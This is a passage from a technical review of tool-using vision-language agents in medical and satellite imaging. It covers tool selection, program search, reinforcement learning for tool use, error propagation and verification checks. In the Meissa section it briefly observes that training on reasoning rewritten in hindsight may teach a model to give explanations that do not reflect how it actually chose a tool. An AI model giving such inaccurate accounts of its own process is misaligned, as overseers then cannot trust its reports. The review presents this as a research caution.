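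He and colleagues used the same set-up for Alzheimer's diagnosis, chest X-rays and questions about patient records, with different tools for each. One untrained central model can evidently work with several sets of tools. But the researchers never added, removed or replaced a tool while keeping the task the same, so they did not measure the effect of adding one. Although the central model was untrained, they fine-tuned an MRI classifier for the Alzheimer's task before registering it.

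MedOrch's headline accuracy of 93.26% for Alzheimer's diagnosis is also generous, because it counts a case as correct if any of five attempts is right, and a doctor wouldn't know which attempt to believe. A single attempt scored 88.71%, just below the 89.05% of the best earlier system, and a majority vote over five attempts scored 89.93%. MedOrch had a clear lead in predicting a patient's later diagnosis, at 38.61% against 31.01% with one attempt each.

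Zhou and colleagues come closer to testing what adding a tool does. They had a coding agent combine existing tools into new ones for four benchmarks, without changing the weights of the central model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The new tools added 8.2 and 4.5 points on two benchmarks where the failures pointed to a missing operation, but only 0.2 and 0.1 on the other two, where the central model mostly needed clearer instructions. Rewriting the prompts and tool descriptions added 4.1 and 3.7 points on the second pair and slightly lowered the scores on the first. Before adding a tool, it therefore helps to check whether the system lacks an operation or only needs better prompts and tool descriptions.

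Tools that the task doesn't need can hurt performance. Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 toolboxes of simulated tools that always returned correct outputs. It completed the whole chain of calls correctly in 85.6% of cases with 12 to 15 tools, 76.6% with 27 to 34, and 42.5% with 169. The researchers also describe these three levels as increasing task difficulty, so the number of tools may not explain the whole drop. In the OpenVLHarness tests, both Qwen3-VL models lost a little under two points even on questions where they called no tool, which suggests that the longer prompt itself slightly lowers scores.

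Zheng and colleagues also hid a necessary tool in 660 cases and let the system train a replacement. It completed the task in 94.5% of the easiest cases and 65.4% of the hardest, and building the tool took an average of 12 and 29 minutes, respectively. Failures came more often from connecting a tool incorrectly than from lacking one that could do the job. Among 100 failures, 48 involved wrong parameters and 27 involved a tool that lacked the necessary function.

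### Choosing among similar specialists

A growing toolbox often ends up with several tools for the same job, and their cards may look nearly identical. *Picking the Right Specialist* studies this with 55 chest X-ray models: 17 that detect diseases, 19 that write reports, 13 that answer questions and six that mark regions. No model was best throughout. One disease detector had the highest accuracy on both test collections but the lowest F1 score, because it missed most of the findings.

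The proposed selector, ToolSelect, relies on examples instead of a written card. Each specialist comes with 16 to 64 reference cases, each with an image, the correct answer and the specialist's answer. For a new image, the selector gives most weight to the reference cases that resemble it and estimates which specialist to trust. The table shows results for one disease collection and for multiple-choice questions.

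| Method of choosing | Disease detection, F1 (%) | Questions, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20.8 | 46.5 |
| Best single model | 24.8 | 63.2 |
| Best of ten existing selection methods | 24.4 | 63.7 |
| ToolSelect | 59.9 | 72.0 |
| Perfect choice for each case | 66.2 | 96.5 |

The existing methods hardly improved on the best single model, and several did worse. ToolSelect did much better, but it was trained on labelled images from the same collections as the test, an advantage most of the specialists lacked. It also needs every candidate's answer to the new image, so all 17 disease detectors have to run before it can choose one. The perfect-choice figure for questions is a poor target because it counts a question as solvable if any of 13 models gets it right. If each question has four options, at least one of 13 random guessers would be right about 98% of the time.

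Huai and colleagues put this knowledge into the central model. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter VLM, which tried trusting one or the other of two question-answering tools and was rewarded when its final answer was correct. When the tools disagreed and at least one was right, the trained model picked a correct answer 63.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model with the same tools but without this training. The published percentages imply 174 such conflicts, so the difference is only 11 answers.

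The researchers used only two tools because each additional tool markedly increases training time. This means that tools can be added without retraining only in a limited sense. A central model can call a new tool as soon as it has the tool's card, but to learn from experience when to trust the tool, it needs labelled cases and, in this design, another round of training.

### What an eighth tool adds

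When a system with seven specialists gains an eighth, the number of pairs among its *n* tools, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, rises from 21 to 28. The new tool's output can conflict with that of any of the seven existing tools. The number of subsets of tools that a case might use, 2ⁿ, doubles from 128 to 256, including the empty subset. Counting different call orders would increase this number further.

At most seven new pairs matter, since tools as different as a text reader and a tumour segmenter rarely answer the same question, but among similar tools all pairs do. The 17 disease detectors form 136 pairs, and an eighteenth would add 17 more. The benefit often grows much more slowly than the number of pairs, as it did in Gan and colleagues' chest X-ray study.

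No team will test all 256 subsets, but a team can realistically run the complete system with and without the new tool on the same cases, then separately examine cases where the new tool contradicts an old one. If two tools disagree on 10% of images, collecting 30 disagreements takes about 300 images with known answers. The same images can be used for all seven pairs.

### Retesting after an unannounced update

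Existing tools can also change. A routine software update may replace a local model, and the operator of a remote service can change it at any time. For local tools, the developer can fix the version and store a checksum of the weights, which exposes any change to the file. For remote tools, the practical safeguard is to rerun a set of test inputs every day and compare the results with stored outputs.

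The size of this set matters. If an update alters the output on 5% of images, a set of 16 random images has a 56% chance of including at least one of them, and a set of 64 has a 96% chance. Tools that give slightly different outputs on every run need a tolerance instead of an exact match. Once a change comes to light, each of these tests can reveal a different fault:

| Test to run again | Fault it can reveal |
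|---|---|
| Stored inputs, compared field by field | New units, box formats, labels or status codes |
| The tool alone on labelled cases | Lower accuracy, or scores that no longer suit the old threshold |
| Cases where it contradicts a similar tool | A rule for settling conflicts that now favours the wrong one |
| The whole system on the same questions as before | Right answers that have become wrong |

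The last test should compare answers one by one, because an average can hide large changes in both directions. When Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra with and without tools this way, they found that the tools corrected 2,336 answers and made 700 correct answers wrong. An update that corrected 50 answers and introduced 50 new errors would not change the average, even if all the new errors involved the same kind of patient.

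Anything that learned from the old version of a specialist may also need updating. ToolSelect's reference cases contain the specialist's old answers, so someone has to run the new version on those images. A central model like the one Huai and colleagues trained learned how much to rely on the old version, so it may need retraining. The performance entry on the tool card will also be out of date. If the tool is a medical device, the change may also need legal approval.

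### Keeping images away from the central model

The interface also determines what data leaves the local system. Erdur and colleagues used commercial central models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) but ran every imaging tool locally. The central model receives text and *opaque pointers*, which are names that stand for images without revealing their content. It can call a local program to segment the scan behind one pointer, receive a second pointer for the mask, and call another program to measure the volume, which is the only result returned as text.

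The central models handled this well. On 565 questions about single scans, GPT-5.1 gave the expected values 94.2% of the time when a single agent had all the tools. It reached 96.6% when separate agents for preparation, segmentation and analysis passed the full history to one another, but only 81.6% when an additional planner gave them instructions. On 267 questions that compared scans over time, the single agent did best, at 94.4%. Most of the shortfall came from missing answers rather than wrong values. The benchmark draws on only 41 sets of scans, so these percentages are weak evidence of how the system would perform on unusual patients.

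Erdur and colleagues gave each tool one small operation, partly to make it easier to add tools later. This design needs more calls, about 12 for a comparison over time, and they note that a single wrong call can spoil the result. If each call had an independent 99% chance of being right, all 12 would be right about 89% of the time.

Pointers keep the images private, but the question and the tumour's volume and location still go to the outside company. A name or date in a file path would too, if the wrapper let it through. The central model also can't check a mask against the image, as RSure-Agent could when it found the swimming pool. A hospital that wants both privacy and visual checks can run an open-weight VLM on its own computers, either as the central model or just to inspect overlays and report the result in text. It would probably lose some accuracy. In the OpenVLHarness tests, Qwen3-VL-32B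 averaged 50.9 with tools, while GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3 without any.

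## Choosing and ordering tool calls

To count the tomatoes in a crowded photograph, a system might run a detector, delete duplicate boxes, then cut the image into tiles and run the detector again if it seems to have missed some tomatoes. A developer can prompt a general model to choose each step as it goes, or to write the whole sequence as a program. The developer can also search for a program that does well on labelled images, or train the model to use tools so that it learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next action.

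| What sets the order | Cost | After a failed call | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompted model, step by step | Several model calls per question | The model reads the error and may try another tool, or repeat itself | A trace of each case, after it has run |
| A program written once | One model call per question or task | The program stops unless its code has a fallback | The code, before it runs |
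| A program found by search | Labelled images and dozens of model calls at the start, then none | Only fallbacks in the code help | One program and the history of its revisions |
| A learned policy | Thousands of traces, GPU time, and model calls per question | As with prompting, but with practice at using the tools | Traces and test results |

### Prompted steps and written programs

*VTOS* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared most of these methods on 100 photographs, each with 10 to 100 objects to count, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model and Grounding DINO as the detector. CodeAct, one of the methods tested, has the model write code for each image. The error in the table is the average gap between the estimated and true counts.

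| Method | Error (objects) | Model calls per image |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, asked for the number | 35.1 | 1 |
| ReAct: Sonnet with the detector | 46.3 | Up to 6 |
| CodeAct: Sonnet writes code | 39.4 | 1 |
| Detector alone, confidence threshold 0.20 | 39.3 | 0 |
| Hand-designed pipeline | 47.1 | 0 |
| Searched program, without observers | 32.8 | 0 |
| Searched program, with observers | 23.4 | 0 |

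Sonnet counted objects less accurately when it called a detector in a loop than when it was asked directly for the number, and almost all of the error came from objects it missed. It did better, with fewer calls, when it wrote code, but no better than the detector alone at a good threshold.

The hand-designed pipeline used the same tools as the searched program, with thresholds tuned on 20 images. Because it performed poorly, Ge and colleagues conclude that the gain came from the search and not from the tools. But the pipeline is a weak baseline, because the detector alone beat it by almost eight objects. Even allowing for 0.20 being the best of four thresholds on the test images, a good engineer could probably write a better pipeline.

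### How VTOS searches for a program

VTOS looks for one program that works across a whole task. It also writes *observers*, which are programs that look for patterns in the failures of the best candidates. Labelled images supply the scores, and the observers supply possible reasons for them. Each round has five steps:

1. The language model writes three candidate programs, using only tools from an approved list.
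2. Each candidate runs on 60 labelled images in a separate process. If it crashes, it gets the lowest possible score, and the error message stays on record for later rounds.
3. The system ranks all candidates so far on two measures, such as counting error and box overlap, and adds the two ranks.
4. The same language model writes an observer for the top candidates. The observer can use ordinary image processing and make up to five VLM calls.
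5. The language model adds the findings to a shared file, where it marks each hypothesis as confirmed, refuted, partly confirmed or unverified. The next round starts from this file and the best programs.

After 15 rounds, the best candidates run on 20 more labelled images, and the one with the lowest combined rank becomes the final program. It calls the vision tools directly, without a VLM.

The counting program started as a single detector call. The scores below measure box overlap on the training images, as a percentage.

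| Round | Diagnosis | Change to the program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | One detector call at threshold 0.10 | 24.8 |
| 1 | Duplicate boxes inflate the count | Detect at two thresholds, merge, delete duplicates | 31.6 |
| 2 | In crowded areas, the program merges separate objects | Vary the duplicate rule with crowding | 32.4 |
| 3 | Images with fewer than 40 detections have missed objects | Cut those images into four tiles and detect again | 33.5 |
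| 12 | A dense image still has too few detections | New conditions for tiling | 35.9 |

The program is short enough for a person to check against the recorded diagnosis of its errors. In the second round, the diagnosis was that the program merged too many boxes in crowded areas, so the fix would be to require more overlap there before treating boxes as duplicates. The published code does the reverse, deleting boxes at a smaller overlap when the image is crowded, yet the score rose slightly. A recorded diagnosis is therefore not a reliable explanation of why a change worked.

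### What the search costs and gains

Ge and colleagues estimate that a search takes about 45 language-model calls, or three per round. On that basis, their method uses fewer total calls than ReAct after eight images and fewer than CodeAct after 45. The estimate seems to leave out the VLM calls inside the observers, which could number 75. Including them would raise the thresholds to 20 and 120 images, still few for a task that repeats daily. The search also runs 45 candidate programs on 60 images each, and someone has to label 80 images beforehand.

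Separate searches with the observers consistently ended with lower errors, between 19.6 and 23.4 objects, compared with 30.3 to 33.5 without them. An average error of 23 is still large when the median count is 47 objects in the less crowded half of the photographs and 81 in the denser half. The program overcounted by about nine objects in the less crowded half and undercounted by about 17 in the denser half. These errors partly cancel, so the overall bias of −4 is smaller than the bias in either half.

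The advantage was smaller in a second task, outlining diseased areas on plant species that were not in the images used for the search. The program found by the search had an overlap score of 39.4, against 36.3 for a VisProg program and 36.6 for a standard pipeline of detector and segmenter. On a stricter overlap measure, the VisProg program scored slightly higher. Ge and colleagues also say that the search offers little when one well-tuned tool is enough, so they excluded photographs with fewer than ten objects from the counting test.

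Once the program is in use, no model reads its error messages. If the detector returns nothing because a file is corrupt, the program may tile the image, try again and report a count of zero. The program therefore needs the status codes described earlier and a rule that sends failed cases to a person or a general model.

### MedVistaGym: rewarding successful tool use

A model with a learned policy can still adapt its choice of tool at each step, but it practises with the tools first. The training environment in *MEDVISTAGYM* has 15 tools that enlarge or enhance medical images, find and outline structures, classify findings, and search medical sources. The paper's main model is InternVL3-8B, an open-weight VLM.

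Training starts with traces from GPT-5, which answers medical questions by calling the real tools. The researchers keep only traces with a correct final answer, have GPT-5 grade the reasoning, and fine-tune the smaller model on the best ones. Reinforcement learning follows. The model makes eight attempts at each question, with up to six tool calls per attempt, and each attempt earns a reward:

*R* = *R*(format) + *R*(answer) + *R*(tool)

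The first part rewards the prescribed layout and the second a correct answer. The third applies only if the model called a tool and also got the answer right. Training then compares each attempt with the other seven:

*A* = (*R* − mean of the eight rewards) / their standard deviation

Attempts with a positive *A* become more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose each part is worth one point. Four attempts are right with a tool and score 3, two are right without one and score 2, and two are wrong and score 1. The mean is 2.25 and the values of *A* are about +0.9, −0.3 and −1.5, so training would make a correct answer without a tool less likely. The prescribed layout also includes a tool call, so the real penalty may be larger. This reward can teach a model how to use tools, but not when to do without them. It also doesn't check whether a crop contained the evidence for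 the answer.

The table gives average accuracy on six sets of medical questions.

| InternVL3-8B | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained, no tools | 54.7 |
| Untrained, with tools | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without tools | 52.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with tools, no traces first | 50.7 |
| Traces only, with tools | 56.7 |
| Traces, then reinforcement learning with tools | 63.1 |

The untrained model scored 16 points lower with the tools than without them, so the gain from training looks far larger when measured against the untrained model with tools. Measured against the model without tools, the gain is 8.4 points, and about three-quarters of it comes from one question set, SLAKE, where accuracy rose from 43.1% to 81.4%. On another set, VQA-RAD, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.8%.

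The researchers also sorted the errors of two untrained models by hand. The table shows the percentage of sampled failures with each type of error, and a failure can have more than one type.

| Error | GPT-5 | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | 2.8 | 11.7 |
| Wrong argument name | 0 | 16.1 |
| Invalid format for a value | 19.2 | 21.0 |
| Valid format but wrong value, such as an irrelevant region | 22.1 | 56.7 |
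| Malformed tool output, or output misread | 31.9 | 15.5 |
| Wrong reasoning after the tool ran | 11.6 | 73.8 |

A wrapper with typed inputs can catch the first three kinds of error, but not InternVL3-8B's two most common ones, which are looking in the wrong place and drawing the wrong conclusion. Training raised the share of correctly formed and chosen calls from 24.2% to 98.96%, and the researchers report that it also removed most of the reasoning errors. They measured the drop in reasoning errors on cases the untrained model had failed, where almost any change would bring some improvement.

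### Meissa: learning when to answer directly

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *MEISSA*, tried to teach the decision that MedVistaGym's reward leaves out. Meissa is the small medical model from the CT benchmark, and it started as Qwen3-VL-4B. Its roughly 40,000 training traces fall into three groups according to which model could solve the question:

- If Qwen3-VL-4B already answered correctly, the trace shows a direct answer.
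- If it failed but Gemini-3-flash succeeded without tools, the trace shows Gemini's reasoning.
- If both failed, Gemini worked with tools or in another interactive set-up, such as a simulated consultation, and the researchers kept the trace if it ended in the right answer.

For the last group, Gemini also rewrote its reasoning after learning the answer, keeping the calls in the same order. Training used both versions. The rewritten traces helped more on familiar question sets, while the originals helped more on unfamiliar ones. A model trained on tidy explanations written in hindsight may learn to produce similar ones, even if they don't reflect how it chose a tool.

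Generating the data took about 105,000 Gemini calls and cost $450. Training took about 12 hours on eight GPUs. Chen and colleagues then compared ways of using the trained model on 2,500 chest X-ray questions from ChestAgentBench, which they had kept out of training.

| Strategy | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 54.2 | 1.2 |
| Always use tools | 45.9 | 10.6 |
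| Meissa decides | 62.8 | 4.1 |
| Perfect choice for each question | 63.2 | 3.4 |

If the perfect choice was between the first two strategies, the figures imply that forced tool use corrected 9.0% of all answers and made 17.3% wrong. Meissa answered 72% of questions directly and came within half a percentage point of the perfect choice's accuracy. This may be partly because optional tool calls went better than forced ones. Gemini-3-flash with the same tools was more accurate, at 72.7%, but took 87 seconds per question.

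Across all the tests, Meissa scored 17.3 points higher than untrained Qwen3-VL-4B in the same tool-using set-ups. It scored 6.1 points higher than Qwen3-VL-4B fine-tuned on the same questions with only the final answers, which is the fairer comparison. The order of the calls contributed to this gain, as accuracy on the X-ray questions fell from 62.8% to 55.1% when the researchers shuffled the steps within the traces.

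What a model learns about using tools carries over best to similar tools. The model from *MEDVISTAGYM* scored 72.8% on SLAKE with SAM 2, a segmenter it had not trained with, about the same as with a familiar segmenter. Meissa did much less well with the CT benchmark's unfamiliar measuring tools until it trained on them.

*RemoteAgent* describes a simpler way to limit tool use in satellite imagery, based on the form of the output. It uses reinforcement learning to train the VLM on five tasks that the VLM handles itself, such as counting and scene classification, with 1,000 examples each. The VLM sends requests for masks to specialists. Training includes no tool calls, so the system depends on the original model's ability to follow tool instructions. ToolGate instead filters individual calls.

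### Repeated zooming and recovery from failed calls

Before training, Qwen3-VL-4B sometimes zoomed without making progress. When asked whether a photograph showed tumours on both ovaries, it zoomed seven times in a row, mostly by applying the same crop coordinates to an image it had already cropped. It never looked at the right side and ran out of rounds without answering. In another case, it repeatedly cropped a 439 × 434 pixel image down to an unreadable 68 × 24.

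Chen and colleagues report that training largely fixed this, but Meissa could still get stuck. When asked why a patient's X-rays looked normal despite lung disease, it kept calling tools to find an abnormality until the software stopped it after 25 steps. Every tool-use trace it was trained on had ended in a correct answer, so it had no examples of giving up when the tools provided nothing useful.

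A rule against repeated calls, like the one in RSure-Agent, can stop some loops. It won't catch repeated zooming if every crop gets a new file name, so the zoom tool should also reject crops below a minimum size.

When a tool returns an error, a model can switch to another tool. Asked whether a microscope image contained pinworms, Meissa zoomed in four times, until the crop was too small to save and the tool returned an error. It then ran BiomedParse, a text-prompted segmenter, on the original image and correctly answered yes. The switch let Meissa continue, but its answer was not well supported, because BiomedParse can mark things that are not there. The segmenter marked 121,312 pixels as "gastrointestinal tissue" in an image that had none, and Meissa accepted the result.

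Meissa recovered from a more difficult failure in a broken-rib case. One tool kept returning the same two words and another crashed, but the model combined a third tool's report with its own reading of the image and answered correctly. It recovered in 10 of 14 such cases on ChestAgentBench. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 92%.

### Draft and Refine: choosing by use of the image

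A VLM sometimes answers from the wording of a question and hardly uses the image. *Draft and Refine with Visual Experts* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the VLM uses relevant parts of the image and chooses the specialist that increases this the most. The VLM needs no further training.

The VLM first drafts an answer. A language model then lists visible things related to the question, such as "shoes", "feet" and "clothing" for "What is the man wearing on his feet?" A segmentation model marks where these appear in the image to make a relevance map. The system hides parts of the image in 16 different ways, some covering relevant areas and others irrelevant ones, and asks the VLM the question again each time.

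Let *s* be the similarity between the draft and the answer to a masked image, with 1 meaning the same answer. The score is

*U* = *α* × average(1 − *s*, relevant parts hidden) + (1 − *α*) × average(*s*, irrelevant parts hidden)

The weight *α* is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the relevance map is sharp. Suppose *α* is 0.6, hiding the man's feet reduces the similarity to 0.3, and hiding the background leaves it at 0.9. Then *U* is 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.78. For an answer guessed from the question alone, the similarity might stay at 0.9 in both cases, and *U* would be 0.42.

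Next, four specialists each process the image. The system draws each result on a separate copy of the image, gets a new answer from the VLM and recalculates *U*. It picks the answer that increases *U* most over the draft, or keeps the draft if none does.

With 16 masked copies for the draft and for each specialist, one question takes 85 runs of the VLM. Jeong and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best specialist, which cut computation by about 70% on average. On a general set of image questions, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 74.9%.

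In tests with seven VLMs on 16 benchmarks, most gains were between zero and three points, and some scores fell. IDEFICS, one of the weaker models, dropped from 43.3% to 36.7% on photographs taken by blind people because it began to answer questions it had previously called unanswerable. In medicine, answering such questions could be worse than the lost accuracy.

The score also predicts improvement only weakly, with an average correlation of about 0.27 on general image questions. It measures whether an answer depends on certain parts of the image, not whether the answer is right. If a detector boxes the wrong man and the VLM describes his shoes, hiding them will change the answer, so *U* will be high even though the answer is wrong.

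### Which method suits which task

For a fixed, repeated task, a developer should start with a plain pipeline and adjust its thresholds on labelled images. A search like VTOS becomes worthwhile if the errors remain large and vary with the scene, and if someone can label about 80 images. The search produces a single program that a person can review once and rerun after every tool update.

Open-ended questions need a model that chooses tool calls as it goes. Prompting is the easiest way to start, as long as ordinary code limits the number of calls and blocks repeated ones. A low limit may be enough. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Meissa scored 55.6% without tools, 60.4% with up to three calls and 61.3% with no limit. Training makes sense when there are many questions and the tools rarely change, or when the data must stay on site and the local model uses tools poorly. The training examples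 should include questions that need no tool.

Draft and Refine suits questions where the VLM tends to ignore the image and a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter. Many systems will receive both routine and open requests, and their central model can call a reviewed program as one more tool. The model then chooses when to run a counting program, for example, without choosing the steps the program follows.

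## How a tool's error reaches the final answer, and checks that stop it

Whatever order a system calls its tools in, later steps build on earlier results, so one wrong output can cause errors in everything computed from it. The risk grows with the length of the chain, though a common formula doesn't describe that growth quite accurately.

### The arithmetic of a chain

If each step is right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the probability that all *n* steps are right is

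*P* = *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.95, this gives 77% over five steps and 60% over ten. Even at 0.99, it falls below 50% after 69 steps, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Real tasks are long enough for this to matter. The 248 satellite-data tasks in EarthBench, which was released with *Earth-Agent*, take an average of 5.4 reasoning steps each.

The formula assumes that every error makes the final answer wrong and that nothing corrects it. But some errors are harmless. In the CT benchmark, for example, noisy spleen volumes still led to the right grade. Models correct other errors by calling the tool again when a value looks implausible.

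Errors also depend on one another. In reasoning traces that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses, models made a mistake in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and in 8.9% of steps that followed a wrong one. For a given average error rate, such correlation makes long tasks fail less often than *p*ⁿ predicts, although *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that it makes them fail faster. With two steps, the probability that both are right is *p*² plus the covariance of their errors. If each step is right 95% of the time, both are right in 95% of cases when their errors always coincide, compared with 90.25% when they are independent. Correlation concentrates the errors in fewer chains, but a chain that has gone wrong once is less likely to recover.

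*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests models on sequences of up to 20 dependent tasks that use software services. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the tasks when it did them separately, which predicts about 35% success over 20 tasks if failures are independent, but it succeeded in 72.7% of the long sequences. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checks only the last task and the earlier results that later tasks depend on. The rest is probably because a model that handles the start of a scenario well tends to handle the remainder well too.

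A builder therefore can't calculate a system's accuracy from the accuracy of its tools, and has to run whole tasks.

### Separating propagation from ordinary decline

Models may do worse on long tasks because early errors have spoiled the later inputs, or simply because there is more text to keep track of. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, separated the two effects by testing each step in two ways. In one, the model received a fully correct history of the earlier steps. In the other, it continued from its own history, mistakes included. If the accuracies are *p* and *g*, the share of ability lost to the model's own earlier errors is

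*L* = 1 − *g*/*p*

The tasks used made-up tools that turned one whole number into another by a hidden formula. Whether the number was even or odd determined which tool came next, so one wrong choice changed all the later numbers. The table shows results as percentages for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight language model.

| Steps in the task | Accuracy, correct history | Accuracy, own history | Share lost (*L*) |
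|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 69.2 | 59.2 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| 6 | 57.2 | 17.9 | 68.6 |
| 8 | 54.3 | 17.4 | 68.0 |

Length alone reduced accuracy from 70% to 54%. With the model's own errors in the history, accuracy fell to 17%. A second small model lost almost the same share at six steps. Larger models made too few mistakes for much error to propagate, and Qwen3.6-27B made no mistakes in 298 steps.

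Short tests can hide how errors affect later steps, because an error in the last step has no later step to affect. Llama-3.3-70B looked immune in four-step tasks because six of its seven errors came at the last step, but it lost 19% in six-step tasks.

After a wrong number entered the history, none of the next 869 steps matched the reference answers. The formulas were hidden, so the models had no way to work out the right numbers. Noorain and colleagues then rescored the same calls, giving credit whenever a model continued correctly from the number it had. On this measure, accuracy after an error was only 15% lower for one small model and 32% lower for the other, with wide margins of error.

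Most of the loss thus came from reasonable work on a wrong number. With images, a central model can likewise convert the units, apply the threshold and write the sentence correctly, and still report the area of the wrong object. More careful reasoning later in the chain won't help much, so a check has to come before the wrong value enters the history.

### Errors with and without a signal

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared failures that produce an error message with silent ones on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Six models ran the tasks a total of 1,920 times, with at most one fault per run. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed arguments produced error messages. A fourth kind of fault altered the result without any message, for example by changing a number by 20–60% or dropping an item from a list.

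| What happened | Runs in which the model treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| Fault with an error message | 91.3% |
| Silent error | 58.8% |
| No fault | 26.8% |

The last row gives a baseline for how often models report a problem when the call has succeeded. Silent errors raised the rate by 32 points over that baseline, and error messages raised it by almost 65. Another model judged the reactions from the text alone, so a model that detected an error but didn't mention it counts as having missed it.

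Two obvious remedies failed. Reasoning models, which reason at greater length before they act, detected faults 9.3 points less often than the ordinary models from the same families. They changed their next action more often but were no better at completing the task. For one pair of models, Kraishan also added an instruction to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was as expected, but detection of silent errors went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

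Runs with a silent error ended in the same state as a clean run 60.4% of the time, only slightly less often than two clean runs matched each other (63.3%). This comparison covers only changes to things like files and bookings. It misses wrong values that the model reads and repeats in its report to the user, which in image analysis is usually the only output.

Models also struggle with damaged outputs in single-step tasks. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models, which succeeded in 97.9% of undisturbed tasks but only 45.5% when the returned output was altered or incomplete. They succeeded in 91.8% when the tool descriptions were altered. However, some damaged outputs no longer contained the answer. In a sample of the hardest type, where evidence was missing, a person could recover at least part of the answer in 68% of cases, while the best model succeeded in 28%.

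*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured the effect of one error by running the same tasks with and without a single wrong argument in the first tool call. For example, a weather request for London became one for Manchester, so the tool returned valid weather data for the wrong city. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, mostly older ones, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In pairs where the altered call ran without an error message, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The models got 277 tasks in that group right without the change, and 186 of those (67%) wrong with it.

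Two models seemed robust only because they seldom managed to run a tool. The scoring method mattered even more. A panel of three language models judged the same answers against task descriptions that lacked the correct values, and found a rise of only 2.5 points. A team that tests its own system by planting errors therefore needs known correct values to score against.

### How often wrong outputs decide satellite answers

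Planted errors show what one mistake can do, but not how often tools make mistakes in practice. For that, Liu and colleagues, who developed RSure-Agent, analysed traces from 1,229 satellite-imagery tasks run by three earlier systems. They compared the tool outputs with expert reference traces and calculated three rates:

- The *dependence rate* is the share of all tasks in which later reasoning uses at least one tool output.
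- The *error rate* is the share of those dependent tasks that contain at least one silent error.
- The *error propagation rate* is the share of tasks with a silent error in which later reasoning adopts the wrong output and the final answer is wrong in a way that matches it.

Multiplying the three gives the share of all tasks in which the model adopts a tool's wrong output and gives a wrong final answer that matches it. All figures in the table are percentages. TerraLogic is a set of 545 tasks that require long chains of spatial analysis.

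| Test | Central model | Dependence | Error | Propagation | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarthBench | GPT-5 | 88.7 | 22.7 | 82.0 | 16.5 |
| ThinkGeo | GPT-4o | 91.7 | 41.3 | 91.5 | 34.7 |
| TerraLogic | GPT-4o | 88.1 | 39.8 | 93.2 | 32.7 |

These systems had published accuracies of 65.6%, 9.8% and 25.7%. If the analysed runs were about as accurate, wrong tool outputs that the systems accepted account for 48% of the failures on EarthBench, 38% on ThinkGeo and 44% on TerraLogic. On that estimate, even a perfect check on tool outputs would leave more than half of the failures on each benchmark.

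An answer that matches a wrong output might also have been wrong without it. This is a serious possibility on ThinkGeo, where about nine in ten tasks failed anyway. EarthBench gives better evidence. If its overall accuracy was 65.6%, at least 82% of the tasks with a silent error failed, compared with at most about 22% of the others. The difference is large, though tasks that cause tool errors may be harder in other ways too. The EarthBench propagation rate is based on only about 50 affected tasks, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 69% to 90%.

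Liu and colleagues describe their propagation rate, which measures naturally occurring errors, as the counterpart of a rate Gurram measured with planted errors. Gurram has since withdrawn that measure because its scoring rule partly determined the result. The satellite figures have their own definition and don't depend on Gurram's measure.

### The order of checks in RSure-Agent

RSure-Agent checks each output before the central model can use it. For these checks, every perception, measurement or calculation tool must return *process evidence*, a record of how it reached its result. For a segmentation, this includes the model and threshold used, the image resolution, and the outlines with their confidence scores. For a measurement, it includes the pixel counts and the numerator and denominator of any ratio. If the data are too poor, the tool returns the status "insufficient" and a reason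 instead of an estimate.

Ordinary code then applies fixed rules. The status must be "ok", all the required fields must be present, the coordinates and statistics must be valid, and the call must not repeat an earlier one. If a calculation needs a region, the mask can't be empty. When a check fails, the central model receives a diagnosis in place of the output. In one task about temperature trends in the Ganges Delta, a call referred to two fields that didn't exist. The central model used the diagnosis to correct the call and reached the right answer.

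For outputs that pass the rules, the system looks up a reliability score. To build the scores, Liu and colleagues ran 1,200 separate tasks with GPT-4o as the central model and recorded 10,795 tool calls. They sorted the calls by type of task and by tool configuration, meaning the tool together with its main settings. The score for each combination is

*r* = (*k* + 1) / (*m* + 2)

where *m* is the number of calls and *k* is the number that ran normally, returned a valid format and belonged to a task with a correct final answer. The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate, so that a few lucky calls can't produce a perfect score. Eight successes in eight calls give 0.90, while 98 in 98 give 0.99. If a detailed configuration has fewer than eight recorded calls, the system uses the score for a broader one, or none at all.

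The verifier runs next. It is the same model as the central model, but it runs in a separate context and can't read the earlier reasoning. It receives the image, the question, the tool call, the output, the process evidence and the reliability score. It is instructed to require stricter evidence when the score is low, but it still checks outputs with high scores.

The verifier then makes one of three decisions. If it accepts the output, the output and its evidence enter the history. If it asks for more evidence, the central model can make up to three follow-up calls. If it rejects the output, the central model has to plan again. In the last two cases, only the decision and the feedback enter the history. All calls count towards the limit of ten. At the end, the central model writes its answer in a fresh context that contains the accepted outputs but not the rejected ones.

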